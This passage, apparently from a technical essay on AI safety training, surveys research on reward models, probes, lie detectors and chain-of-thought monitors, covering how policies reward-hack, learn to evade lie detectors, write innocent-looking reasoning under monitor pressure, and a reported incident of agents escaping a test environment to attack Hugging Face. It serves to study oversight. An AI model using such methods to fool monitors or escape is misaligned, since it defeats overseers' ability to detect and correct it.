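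$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{m-1}.$$

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Two models that are always certain of their answers and get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on 65% of the questions if they were unrelated. If they agree on 90%, their CAPA is 0.71. Two models with 50% accuracy that also agree on 90% would have a CAPA of 0.85, because they have fewer correct answers in common and so must share more mistakes.

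The same example shows how much correlated errors can weaken a judge. Suppose one of the two 80% models judges the other by solving each question and passing only answers that match its own. If the models are unrelated, the judge passes about 7% of the policy's wrong answers. If they agree on 90% of questions, it passes between 50% and 75% of them, depending on how often the models give different wrong answers. It also passes nearly all the correct answers, up from 80%. The gap between the two pass rates, which provides the training signal, shrinks from 73 percentage points to between 19 and 50. The judge's accuracy is 80% in both cases, so a developer who tested only that would miss the difference.

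Goel and colleagues looked for this effect in nine judges and 39 models, using 8,707 difficult questions. The judges decided whether each free-text answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, as measured by CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

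Part of the overall correlation comes from accuracy, since better models resemble good judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. The bias also extended to similar models from other families, so switching to another developer's model as the judge doesn't necessarily remove it. Shared mistakes may explain the bias, but it could also arise if judges favor familiar styles of reasoning. Goel and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, since nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

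They then compared the mistakes of 130 models on two benchmarks, grouping models of similar accuracy and comparing each only with models from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among instruction-tuned models. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and the comparison used only multiple-choice questions. If the trend has continued, a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but the policy is more likely to share those that remain.

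### Reward models from the same pretraining run

Testing transfer requires two judges whose relationship is known. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5, an early Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data, again varying only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, five from each pretraining run.

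The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, for instance, they picked the better summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to choose the best of several outputs. Each reward model gave its own choices the highest scores. Reward models from the same pretraining run rated those choices somewhat lower, and reward models from other runs rated them lower still. When two reward models from different runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time.

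This is fairly direct evidence that errors transfer better between more closely related reward models. An output selected for its high score under one reward model kept more of its inflated score under another from the same pretraining run than under one from a different run. But the experiment measured transfer between reward models, and the policies came from separate pretraining runs, so it doesn't show that a policy from the same run as its judge would find the judge's errors more easily. The search also didn't use any reward model's gradient, and errors found with gradients might transfer better or worse.

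The results also explain why combining several reward models often helps less than developers might hope. Suppose each of $k$ reward models makes errors with variance $s^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. Their average score then has an error variance of

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With five reward models and ρ = 0.2, averaging reduces the variance to 0.36 of its original value. With ρ = 0.8, it reduces the variance only to 0.84, and even an unlimited number of reward models can't bring it below 0.8. Some methods subtract a penalty when the models disagree, but neither this penalty nor Adv-RM can help with an error that all the models make.

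Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models from one pretraining run with ensembles from five different runs. Summaries selected by a single large reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% with an ensemble from one run and 90% with an ensemble from five. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles from five runs also had the fewest cases where an outside evaluator's score fell while the training reward rose. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which may have hidden some of the failures.

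Even the more varied ensembles rewarded several bad habits:

| Task | Change during training | Pattern in the human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | Share written as lists rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists |
| Summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| Factual summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers | Not applicable, since the reward model learned from factual-consistency labels |

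The doubled length fits the explanation from image classifiers. Longer summaries were slightly more likely to be the preferred ones, so length was a useful feature, and optimization increased it far beyond the range where it had been useful. The lists are harder to explain this way, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction on outputs far from the training data. The five pretraining runs shared the same architecture, text corpus and preference labels, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the shared errors. Ensembles that differ in these respects might do better.

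Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less compute, and their members tend to share more. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some ensembles whose members share one network except for the final layer, and others whose members each have their own small add-on matrices. It cites a comparison in which the ensembles with separate matrices resisted exploitation better. That agrees with the earlier results, but the reward models compared had a common base, so the comparison doesn't repeat the test with separate pretraining runs.

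### Reward models from the policy's own family

Training results suggest that developers should not simply choose the reward model least like the policy, even if shared origins make judges easier to fool. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. They then tested the resulting policies on nine benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and coding. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on the benchmarks.

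Some of the reward models started from Tulu models, and others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both lines descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ in the training that followed. The runs below used the same learning rate and one pass through the preference data, so they separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data:

| Reward model's starting model | Preference data | Reward model's accuracy score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 answers |
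|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 59.1–60.0 | 59.5–60.3 | 53.0–53.6 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 | 55.7–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models were more accurate on the benchmark but trained worse policies. With both sets of preference data, a policy trained on a Tulu-based reward model gained about 6 points over the original policy, while the policies trained on Llama-based ones gained less than 2. Malik and colleagues reran the training for the Llama-based reward models with a weaker KL penalty, but the gap remained.

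In the last column, however, where the reward model chose among 16 answers the same Tulu policy wrote to each question, the Llama-based reward models did better, so they were evidently good at judging what the policy wrote before training. Their worse results with PPO must arise during training, perhaps because the policy's answers change in ways that a less closely related reward model judges badly, or because the scores give the training algorithm a weaker signal. The experiments don't separate these possibilities, and they involve only one policy. A trial with a Llama Instruct policy would show whether a shared origin helps or Tulu models make better reward models for PPO whatever the policy.

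Malik and colleagues also found, on 977 prompts, that reward models ranked answers from their own starting model's family somewhat higher than other reward models did. This held when they compared reward models trained on the same preference data. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias in judges. The bias didn't prevent the Tulu-based reward models from training better policies. One possible reason is that a mild preference for familiar text keeps the policy near its starting point, as a KL penalty does, but nobody has tested this.

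Labels that go directly into training give the opposite result. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger models improved more when their mistakes differed from the smaller model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, and it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A supervisor with different mistakes can supply correct answers that the student lacks. In PPO, the reward model has to rank answers that the student already writes, so different knowledge may matter less than reliable scores on those answers.

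A shared origin can therefore make a reward model better for training the policy but worse at catching its mistakes. Developers could train with a reward model from the policy's family and check the results with a separate judge that has as little in common with the policy as possible.

### Different data, base models and evidence

Training the judge and the reward model on different preference data protects against mistakes that come from the labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues split human preference data in two and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy on one reward model and measured progress with the other. Both scores rose, but the gap between them widened as the policy moved further from its starting point. The second reward model therefore detected some over-optimization, though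 probably not all of it, despite coming from the same base model. The paper's own reinforcement learning experiments gave a similar result. PaLM 2, a Google model that was not trained on the preference data, revealed more exploitation than the large T5 reward model trained on that data. PaLM 2 also had a different base, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

Unfamiliar data can also make a reward model less useful for training. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, Tulu-based reward models trained only on the Skywork preferences produced policies averaging 57.0 and 58.5, compared with at least 59.5 with Tulu preferences. This drawback doesn't apply to a judge that only checks the finished policy.

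Using a different base model for the judge protects against mistakes that come from pretraining. Even changing the random seed helped in the ensemble experiments. But models from different developers also share mistakes, and some weaknesses seem to be widespread. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language-model judges can pass nearly empty or meaningless answers, and that adding suitable training examples greatly reduces the problem.

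If judges all read the same misleading document, changing their base models may not help. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studied monitors that check payments before an AI agent makes them. It built 12 monitors by having each of four small language models check payments separately against the invoice, the company's own vendor record and the vendor's website. Reading the same source predicted well which monitors would fail together under attack (rank correlation 0.698), but belonging to the same model family predicted almost nothing (0.010). In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave identical verdicts in all 1,020 cases, so using models from three developers was no safer than using one when they read the same forged record.

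The design partly guarantees this pattern, because a forged record could mislead only the monitors that read it. The finding about model families is more informative, though it concerns false evidence rather than mistakes models acquired in training. Zanolini used it to design a rule that approves a payment only if monitors reading at least two different sources approve. On new data, the rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting method. Both approved about 0.1% of fraudulent payments.

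Reward models for chatbots rarely have separate evidence. The members of an ensemble usually all read the same prompt and the same answer, which the policy wrote. Developers can add independent evidence for some tasks, for example by running a program or looking up a cited source, but there is no separate record of whether an essay is good.

Having monitors read separate sources wasn't always enough for payments either. The 12 language-model monitors failed a worst-case test that Zanolini had specified in advance. One attack caused so many monitors to reject correct payments that the remaining approvals all came from monitors reading the same source. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment details with the vendor record fixed this for the attacks he measured. Persuasive text has no effect on such a program, but a forged vendor record would still get past it.

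## Monitors that read the policy's activations or reasoning

Some monitors read the policy's activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes text) or the reasoning it writes before it answers, instead of judging only its answers. The policy's weights produce everything these monitors read, so if a monitor's verdicts affect training, an update can change the evidence without changing the behavior. This can happen even though the policy has no access to the monitor's internals.

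### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the text has some property, such as containing a false claim. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

$$q = \sigma(w\cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ turns the total into a probability. To choose $w$ and $b$, developers run the model on labeled examples and fit the probe to the labels. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), which looks for answers that the prompt doesn't support, fits a probe to each part of each layer and combines their predictions.

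Activations can contain information that a model doesn't give when asked. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote 256 possible corrections or retractions for each suspected false claim. Choosing among them with probes on the model's activations resolved the problem nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by the model's own written grades.

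Training against a probe is unusual because the probe's input can change while the text stays the same. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and only the first affects whether the model states a falsehood. The probe uses both, with $w = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $b = 0$. For $h = (5, 0)$, its total is 4, which gives an estimated 98% chance of a falsehood. If an update changes $h$ to $(5, -10)$, the total becomes −2 and the probe's estimate drops to 12%, even though the model writes the same falsehood. In a real network, later layers may use many of the same numbers as the probe, so such changes could be harder to make without side effects, but a linear probe measures only one direction among thousands.

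### Live and frozen activations

Let $h_\theta(x,y)$ be the activations that a policy with weights θ computes for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. If developers subtract the probe's verdict from the reward, with strength λ, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \lambda\, q(h_\theta(x,y))\right].$$

As with a judge that shares the policy's weights, the gradient has an extra term, here $-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\, q(h_\theta(x,y))]$. An algorithm that backpropagates through the probe uses this term, so it can directly lower the probe's score on answers the policy already writes.

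Reinforcement learning usually leaves this term out. At any given point in training, the prompt and the answer determine the activations, and *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* notes that anyone with the model can reconstruct them by feeding the text back in. So when the algorithm compares several answers to a prompt, the probe's outputs differ only because the texts differ. The updates favor texts that the probe passes. As with a live judge, they also shift the activations for any given text as a side effect, and these shifts could add up over a long run. In 2025, researchers found that reinforcement learning without gradients through the monitor defeated some activation monitors but not others.

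Developers can rule out this drift by running the probe on the activations of a frozen copy of the model as it reads the policy's text. The probe's output is then a fixed function of the text. The probe and the frozen copy together work like any other separate reward model, to which the training algorithm has only query access.

| Design | How an update can lower the alarm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
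| Probe reads the live policy, and its verdict enters the reward | By changing the text, or the activations for the same text | The probe can stop measuring what it was built to measure |
| Probe reads a frozen copy, and its verdict enters the reward | By changing the text | The copy needs extra computation and doesn't know what the policy has learned since |
| Verdict never enters training | Only by accident | The monitor doesn't correct the behavior it finds |

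### Penalties and screening

In 2025, researchers in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with GRPO. A flaw in the test set-up let wrong solutions pass, and the model trained without a monitor exploited it in about 79% of its answers. The researchers compared two remedies that use a monitor's verdicts: subtracting points from flagged answers (a penalty) and leaving flagged answers out of the update (screening). They ran each combination of remedy and monitor three times.

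With a perfect monitor, both remedies worked. The penalty cut exploitation to about 0% and screening to 0.9%, and both models solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. With imperfect monitors, screening failed more often than the penalty. Exploitation rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. A likely reason is that screening removes flagged answers but doesn't discourage them, while exploits the monitor misses still count as successes. When a monitor flags a large share of the answers, missed exploits also make up more of what remains.

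The penalty has a weakness that simple arithmetic exposes. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5 points, an answer that passed the tests earned 3.5, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor caught 90% of exploits, an exploit earned on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is more than an honest failure earned. This happened in one run with a perfect monitor whose verdicts the researchers had flipped 10% of the time. Ignoring false alarms, a monitor that catches a share $t$ of exploits needs a penalty above $3/t$ to make exploits worse than honest failures, or about 3.33 here. If training shifts the policy toward exploits that the monitor misses, $t$ falls and the required penalty rises.

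A larger penalty also makes false alarms more harmful, and the models trained with less accurate monitors generally solved fewer problems. But overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. A probe with 80% accuracy during training held exploitation to 0% when used as a penalty, while the randomly flipped monitor, with 90% accuracy, allowed an average of 15%. A judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time, yet its penalty also gave some protection. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits, and most of its errors were false alarms. For preventing exploitation, how often a monitor misses exploits seems to matter more than how often it is wrong overall, though with only three runs per set-up, chance could have strongly affected these results.

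In the runs that ended in exploitation, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points over the course of training. The policy may have been adapting to the monitors, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

A monitor's outputs can also reach the policy indirectly, through the labels that train a reward model. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied this with 65,000 pairs of answers, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicted information in the prompt. The study simulated cheap labelers who preferred a lie unless a lie detector exposed it. Expensive labelers, who could recognize lies unaided, labeled 5% of the data to train the detector and then reviewed any remaining example it flagged. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of the original model, usually Llama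 3.1 8B.

The simulated labelers assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer, and −1 to a detected lie. Cundy and Gleave point out that lying remains the best policy if the lies go undetected. The policy will therefore be honest only if training fails to find lies that escape detection.

Suppose a policy can't tell which of its lies the detector will catch. If the detector catches a share $t$ of them, a lie is worth on average

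$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t,$$

which is less than the value of the truth once $t$ exceeds one third. Yet the policies trained with GRPO lied in the overwhelming majority of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With a detector that caught 57%, an average lie was worth only 0.29, and the policy lied 93% of the time. Training must have steered it toward lies that the detector tended to miss.

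The detector read the original model's activations and influenced only the labels on a fixed set of answers, so the policy received nothing from it directly. The reward model learned from those labels and acted as a surrogate for the detector, and its scores passed information about the detector's blind spots to the policy. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model that learned the exact values instead of the noisy preferences, the policies generally lied more at the same detection rate.

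Training still ended in honesty under some conditions:

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The detection rate mattered most for GRPO. At rates around 90%, policies were mostly honest, probably because the labels contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn from. Developers can raise the detection rate by accepting more false alarms. Flagging 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% increased the share of lies caught from about 68% to about 91%.

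A stronger KL penalty also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, it pushed the rate of lying toward zero, while a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the true score. Here the reference model had started out as a chat model already trained to be honest, so staying close to it helped keep the policy honest.

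Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. DPO trains on a fixed pair of answers for each prompt and, unlike GRPO, never samples new ones, so it gets little information about which lies get past the detector. Both methods start from the same labels, so the difference isn't due to extra access to the detector.

These results may not carry over to larger models. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They expect detectors to improve with scale, but they expect larger reward models to learn a detector's blind spots from fewer examples. Developers training reasoning models often use weaker KL penalties, which would remove part of the protection. Cundy and Gleave also simulated the cheap labelers with a formula and tested everything on one dataset.

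### Probes as rewards for accuracy

Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward a policy for correcting its own mistakes. One set of probes flags claims that are likely to be false. The policy then reconsiders each flagged claim in a new context, where it can keep, retract or correct the claim. Other probes estimate whether the retraction or correction resolves the problem. The reward is this estimate multiplied by the original model's ratings for readability and relevance. During training, the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model.

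The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Training the policy to write better answers unaided contributed only 10 percentage points of that reduction. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without the training, the same monitor and inserted corrections reduced false claims by about 31%, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on using probes as rewards.

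The training results are still evidence about whether a policy will exploit a probe. As training continued, a separate grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, judged more of the policy's corrections successful. The trained policy also made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become more cautious. After training, the reward probes picked equally good corrections whether they read the policy's own activations or the frozen copy's. This suggests that the activations hadn't drifted much, though the test used only one training run.

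Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct mistakes was easier than learning to fool the probe. They trained for only 360 steps, and they acknowledge that more training might change this. Gemini also supplied the probes' labels, so any consistent mistake it made could have affected both the reward and the evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

The incentives may explain much of the difference from the lie-detector experiments. Cundy and Gleave's labelers valued an undetected lie more than the truth, so a policy could earn more reward by exploiting a flaw in the detector. Prasad and colleagues' reward did not favor false claims for their own sake, and a policy could earn a high score by doing what the developers wanted. Probes also made the reward much cheaper to compute, at about $3,818 for 300 steps compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini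 with web search.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a step-by-step piece of reasoning, before they answer. A monitor can read it for signs of cheating that don't appear in the answer. Reasoning is more exposed to training pressure than activations are, because the policy samples it token by token. Write the reasoning as $c$ and the answer as $a$. The score-function gradient is then

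$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c|x) + \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|x,c)\right)\right].$$

If the reward depends on $c$, two pieces of reasoning that lead to the same answer can earn different rewards. Training favors the one that looks better to the grader, so the policy can learn to write more innocent-looking reasoning without changing its answer. Cundy and Gleave cite earlier work in which training against a monitor of this kind changed the reasoning so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

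If the grader receives only $a$, training still makes reasoning more likely when it leads to high-scoring answers, but the reasoning's appearance doesn't directly affect the reward. The grader could still influence that appearance indirectly, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and habits learned in answers might carry over into the reasoning.

OpenAI has adopted this separation as a guideline. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning but should still penalize models that try to exploit their test environments. Evidence from a model's actions can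 therefore affect its reward, while its reasoning stays available for monitoring.

Developers have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A reviewer from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with the analysis. Anthropic had a similar problem in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These cases suggest that limited exposure doesn't always do obvious damage, but they don't establish how much is safe.

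### Monitors outside the reward

Developers can also run monitors during training without using their verdicts in the reward. OpenAI does this on a large scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's classifiers check activations at every token the model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the compute used by the model activity it monitors.

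Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test of a new monitoring system on records of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the breakout, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test shows that the monitors can recognize a known incident, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform on a policy trained for a long time under their supervision.

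Alerts like these don't change the reward, but they can determine which runs continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates during training how well monitors can detect unsafe behavior, and that a model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. According to FAR.AI's essay, decisions of this kind reintroduce pressure against a monitor.

The leak is much slower than it would be if the verdicts were used in the reward. Choosing one of ten runs conveys at most 3.3 bits about the monitor, whereas pass-or-fail verdicts in the reward can convey up to one bit per answer. Developers who read the alerts and adjust training in response pass on more than choosing a run does, but still far less than an algorithm that uses every verdict.

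Even a slow leak of information about the monitor can make a passing result misleading if developers retrain after each alarm. Suppose a flaw in the training environment makes every run produce a policy that cheats, and the monitor catches 90% of these policies. If developers restart with a new random seed after each alarm, they will need ten runs on average to get a policy that passes, and that policy will also cheat. If they instead investigate the first alarm and fix the environment, they remove the cause without selecting for policies that the monitor misses.

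Cundy and Gleave recommend using a second monitor, kept out of labeling, to check whether the policy has adapted to the monitor used for labeling. But if developers restart training whenever the second monitor flags the policy, its later results also become weaker evidence.

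## Models that can predict how their overseer will judge

A policy that learns only from scores has to produce an answer that its overseer overrates before training can reinforce it. Knowledge of the overseer could help the policy find such answers sooner. The policy might have been trained on descriptions of its reward model's tendencies, or it might be so similar to its judge that its own rating of an answer predicts the score well.

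### Reading about a reward model's biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that found dozens of odd preferences in reward models, such as one for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on most of these preferences, leaving out a few to see whether it would act on those too.

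The finished model also acted on preferences that training had not rewarded. One was for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. When asked for a one-line poem, the model added such a verse about 85% of the time. Another was for telling people to call 911 whenever the conversation touches on law. After listing some top law schools, the model recommended calling 911 in 42% of 50 samples. In another 56%, it reminded the user to vote, which training had rewarded.

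Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on the same documents, which describe 52 biases. Llama then wrote several answers to each of a number of ordinary prompts, sometimes with an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. Another language model scored each answer by counting how many of 46 of the described biases it exploited, and the researchers used DPO to train Llama to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. They tried to remove every example in which any of five other biases could apply.

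DPO increased exploitation of both the rewarded biases and the five held-out ones. Training the model to imitate the high-scoring answers also increased exploitation of the rewarded biases, but it pushed exploitation of the held-out ones below its level after training on the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples in which the answer could have used a held-out bias but didn't. A model that imitates those examples learns not to use the bias. DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so the model learns nothing about a held-out bias from a pair in which neither answer uses it. Whether the knowledge carried over to new biases therefore depended on the training method as well as on what the model had read.

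In a further test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which mentioned a new bias, such as a preference for bullet points. The article attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The model then answered a question about a different article. During training, the original Haiku model's tendency to favor the reward model's preferences over other people's grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama model's tendency grew only slightly, and that increase could have been chance.

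Anthropic researchers later looked inside the Haiku model for the source of these habits. They found an internal feature (a pattern of activity that represents a concept) that had responded almost exclusively to text about the fictional study. In the trained model, it was active in all 100 short chat conversations, but in only one of 100 when they removed the chat formatting. Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12% in one test. The chocolate habit, which training had rewarded directly, depended less on these features and mostly on features related to recipes in general. Repeated reward had apparently built a separate habit, while the unrewarded behavior relied more on what the model had read.

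Scores alone can't reinforce an answer that the policy never writes. But the Haiku model learned to add the verse about the poem without ever being rewarded for it. This suggests that knowledge about an overseer can remove one of the main limits on query access, because it changes which answers the policy tries.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would have this effect, because the researchers supplied the knowledge and also rewarded the model for using it dozens of times. The biases were also invented, so acting on the held-out ones wouldn't necessarily have earned higher scores from any real reward model.

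In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on accurate documents about a programming test environment, then applied reinforcement learning with prompts that didn't mention exploitation. All four learned to pass tests without solving the problems. The models could have learned what to try from the documents, while the scores reinforced whatever worked.

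Published research could supply similar facts about real reward models. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, report that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favors answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. A language model trained on that paper might later recall the finding. But the researchers found these biases by having a language model propose candidates and refine them over repeated rounds, which is closer to trial and error than to self-knowledge, rather than by asking a model what reward models like.

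### Estimates of reward inside the policy

A policy might also learn its reward model's preferences from the scores it receives. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of such learning in models' activations. In one task, they trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward was the sum of human ratings of the words, each from −4 to +4, divided by five. A continuation with two words rated +3 and one rated −1 would earn 1 point.

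They then fitted probes to the trained models' activations on matched sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The probes estimate the feedback implied by the activations, which can be compared with the true reward. If people rated "precious" as positive but the activations implied a negative rating, the model would have learned the feedback imperfectly. As a check, they had GPT-4 describe what individual features of the activations responded to, and the features it linked to the task were similar to those the probes used.

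This method measures what a policy has learned about its feedback, but sentiment is a poor test of whether it has learned anything specific to its reward model, because a language model can tell praise from criticism without being trained on these rewards. A stronger test would use a reward with an arbitrary flaw and check whether the flaw shows up in the policy's activations.

More recent studies look at whether a model's activations predict its success. For a half-finished answer $s$, the quantity of interest is

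$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r \mid s\right],$$

the average reward if the model continues from there. PPO trains a separate critic to estimate this. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that a probe could estimate it from less than 1% of the numbers in one layer of the model, even before the model had written anything. The estimates were only moderately accurate at that point and improved by the end of the answer.

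When Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou set those numbers to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. Zeroing the same share of numbers at random left accuracy at 74.6%. In one layer, the change also hurt other reasoning tasks but had little effect on factual recall. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen numbers might just be unusually large ones that the network needs for many purposes.

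*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses such estimates in training. It fits a light probe to the policy's internal states to predict reward, and uses the prediction as a baseline in place of a separate critic. The probe learns to predict how well the policy does on a prompt across attempts, without verifying the particular answer.

In these two studies, the reward depends mostly on whether the answer is correct, so a good prediction may show only that the model can tell easy problems from hard ones. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and its grader passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The expected reward is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. The model could predict that number exactly without knowing which wrong answers the grader would pass.

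*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) looked more directly at a learned reward model's scores and found that the reward model tended to score two answers similarly when they produced similar activations in the policy's deeper layers. This is useful for improving reward models, but similar answers would usually get similar scores anyway. A probe can also find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. None of this work shows that a policy uses an internal estimate of its grader's mistakes when generating an answer.

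### Predicting one's own behavior

If a policy and its judge come from the same base model, the policy may not need to learn about the judge, because it could predict the judge by predicting itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behavior better than outsiders can. They asked models to predict features of their answer to a given prompt without first writing it out, such as its second character or whether it would favor the short-term or the long-term option.

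Before training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common response would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behavior and tested it on new kinds of prompts. They also trained a different model on the same record of the first model's behavior. If only the record mattered, the second model should have done as well as the first.

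| Behavior to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model trained on its record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, simple properties | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, simple properties | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, changing an answer under pressure | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted simple properties of its own answers better than the other model did, even when the other was more capable. More data didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may internally compute the start of its answer and then determine the property from that.

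The advantage disappeared on questions closer to what an overseer cares about. Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would give way when a user pushed back, a form of sycophancy. Models also failed to predict properties of their long outputs, such as the tone of a film review or the length of a response. If models internally preview the first word or two of their answer, that would explain why they could predict short answers but not properties of long ones.

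The failure to predict long outputs is less of an obstacle to predicting a grade, because a grade is short even if the answer being graded is long. Once a policy has written a draft, it can grade the draft to predict what grade a copy of itself would give. It would need to predict its own long outputs only to foresee the grade of an answer it hadn't written yet.

### Similar models as an alternative explanation

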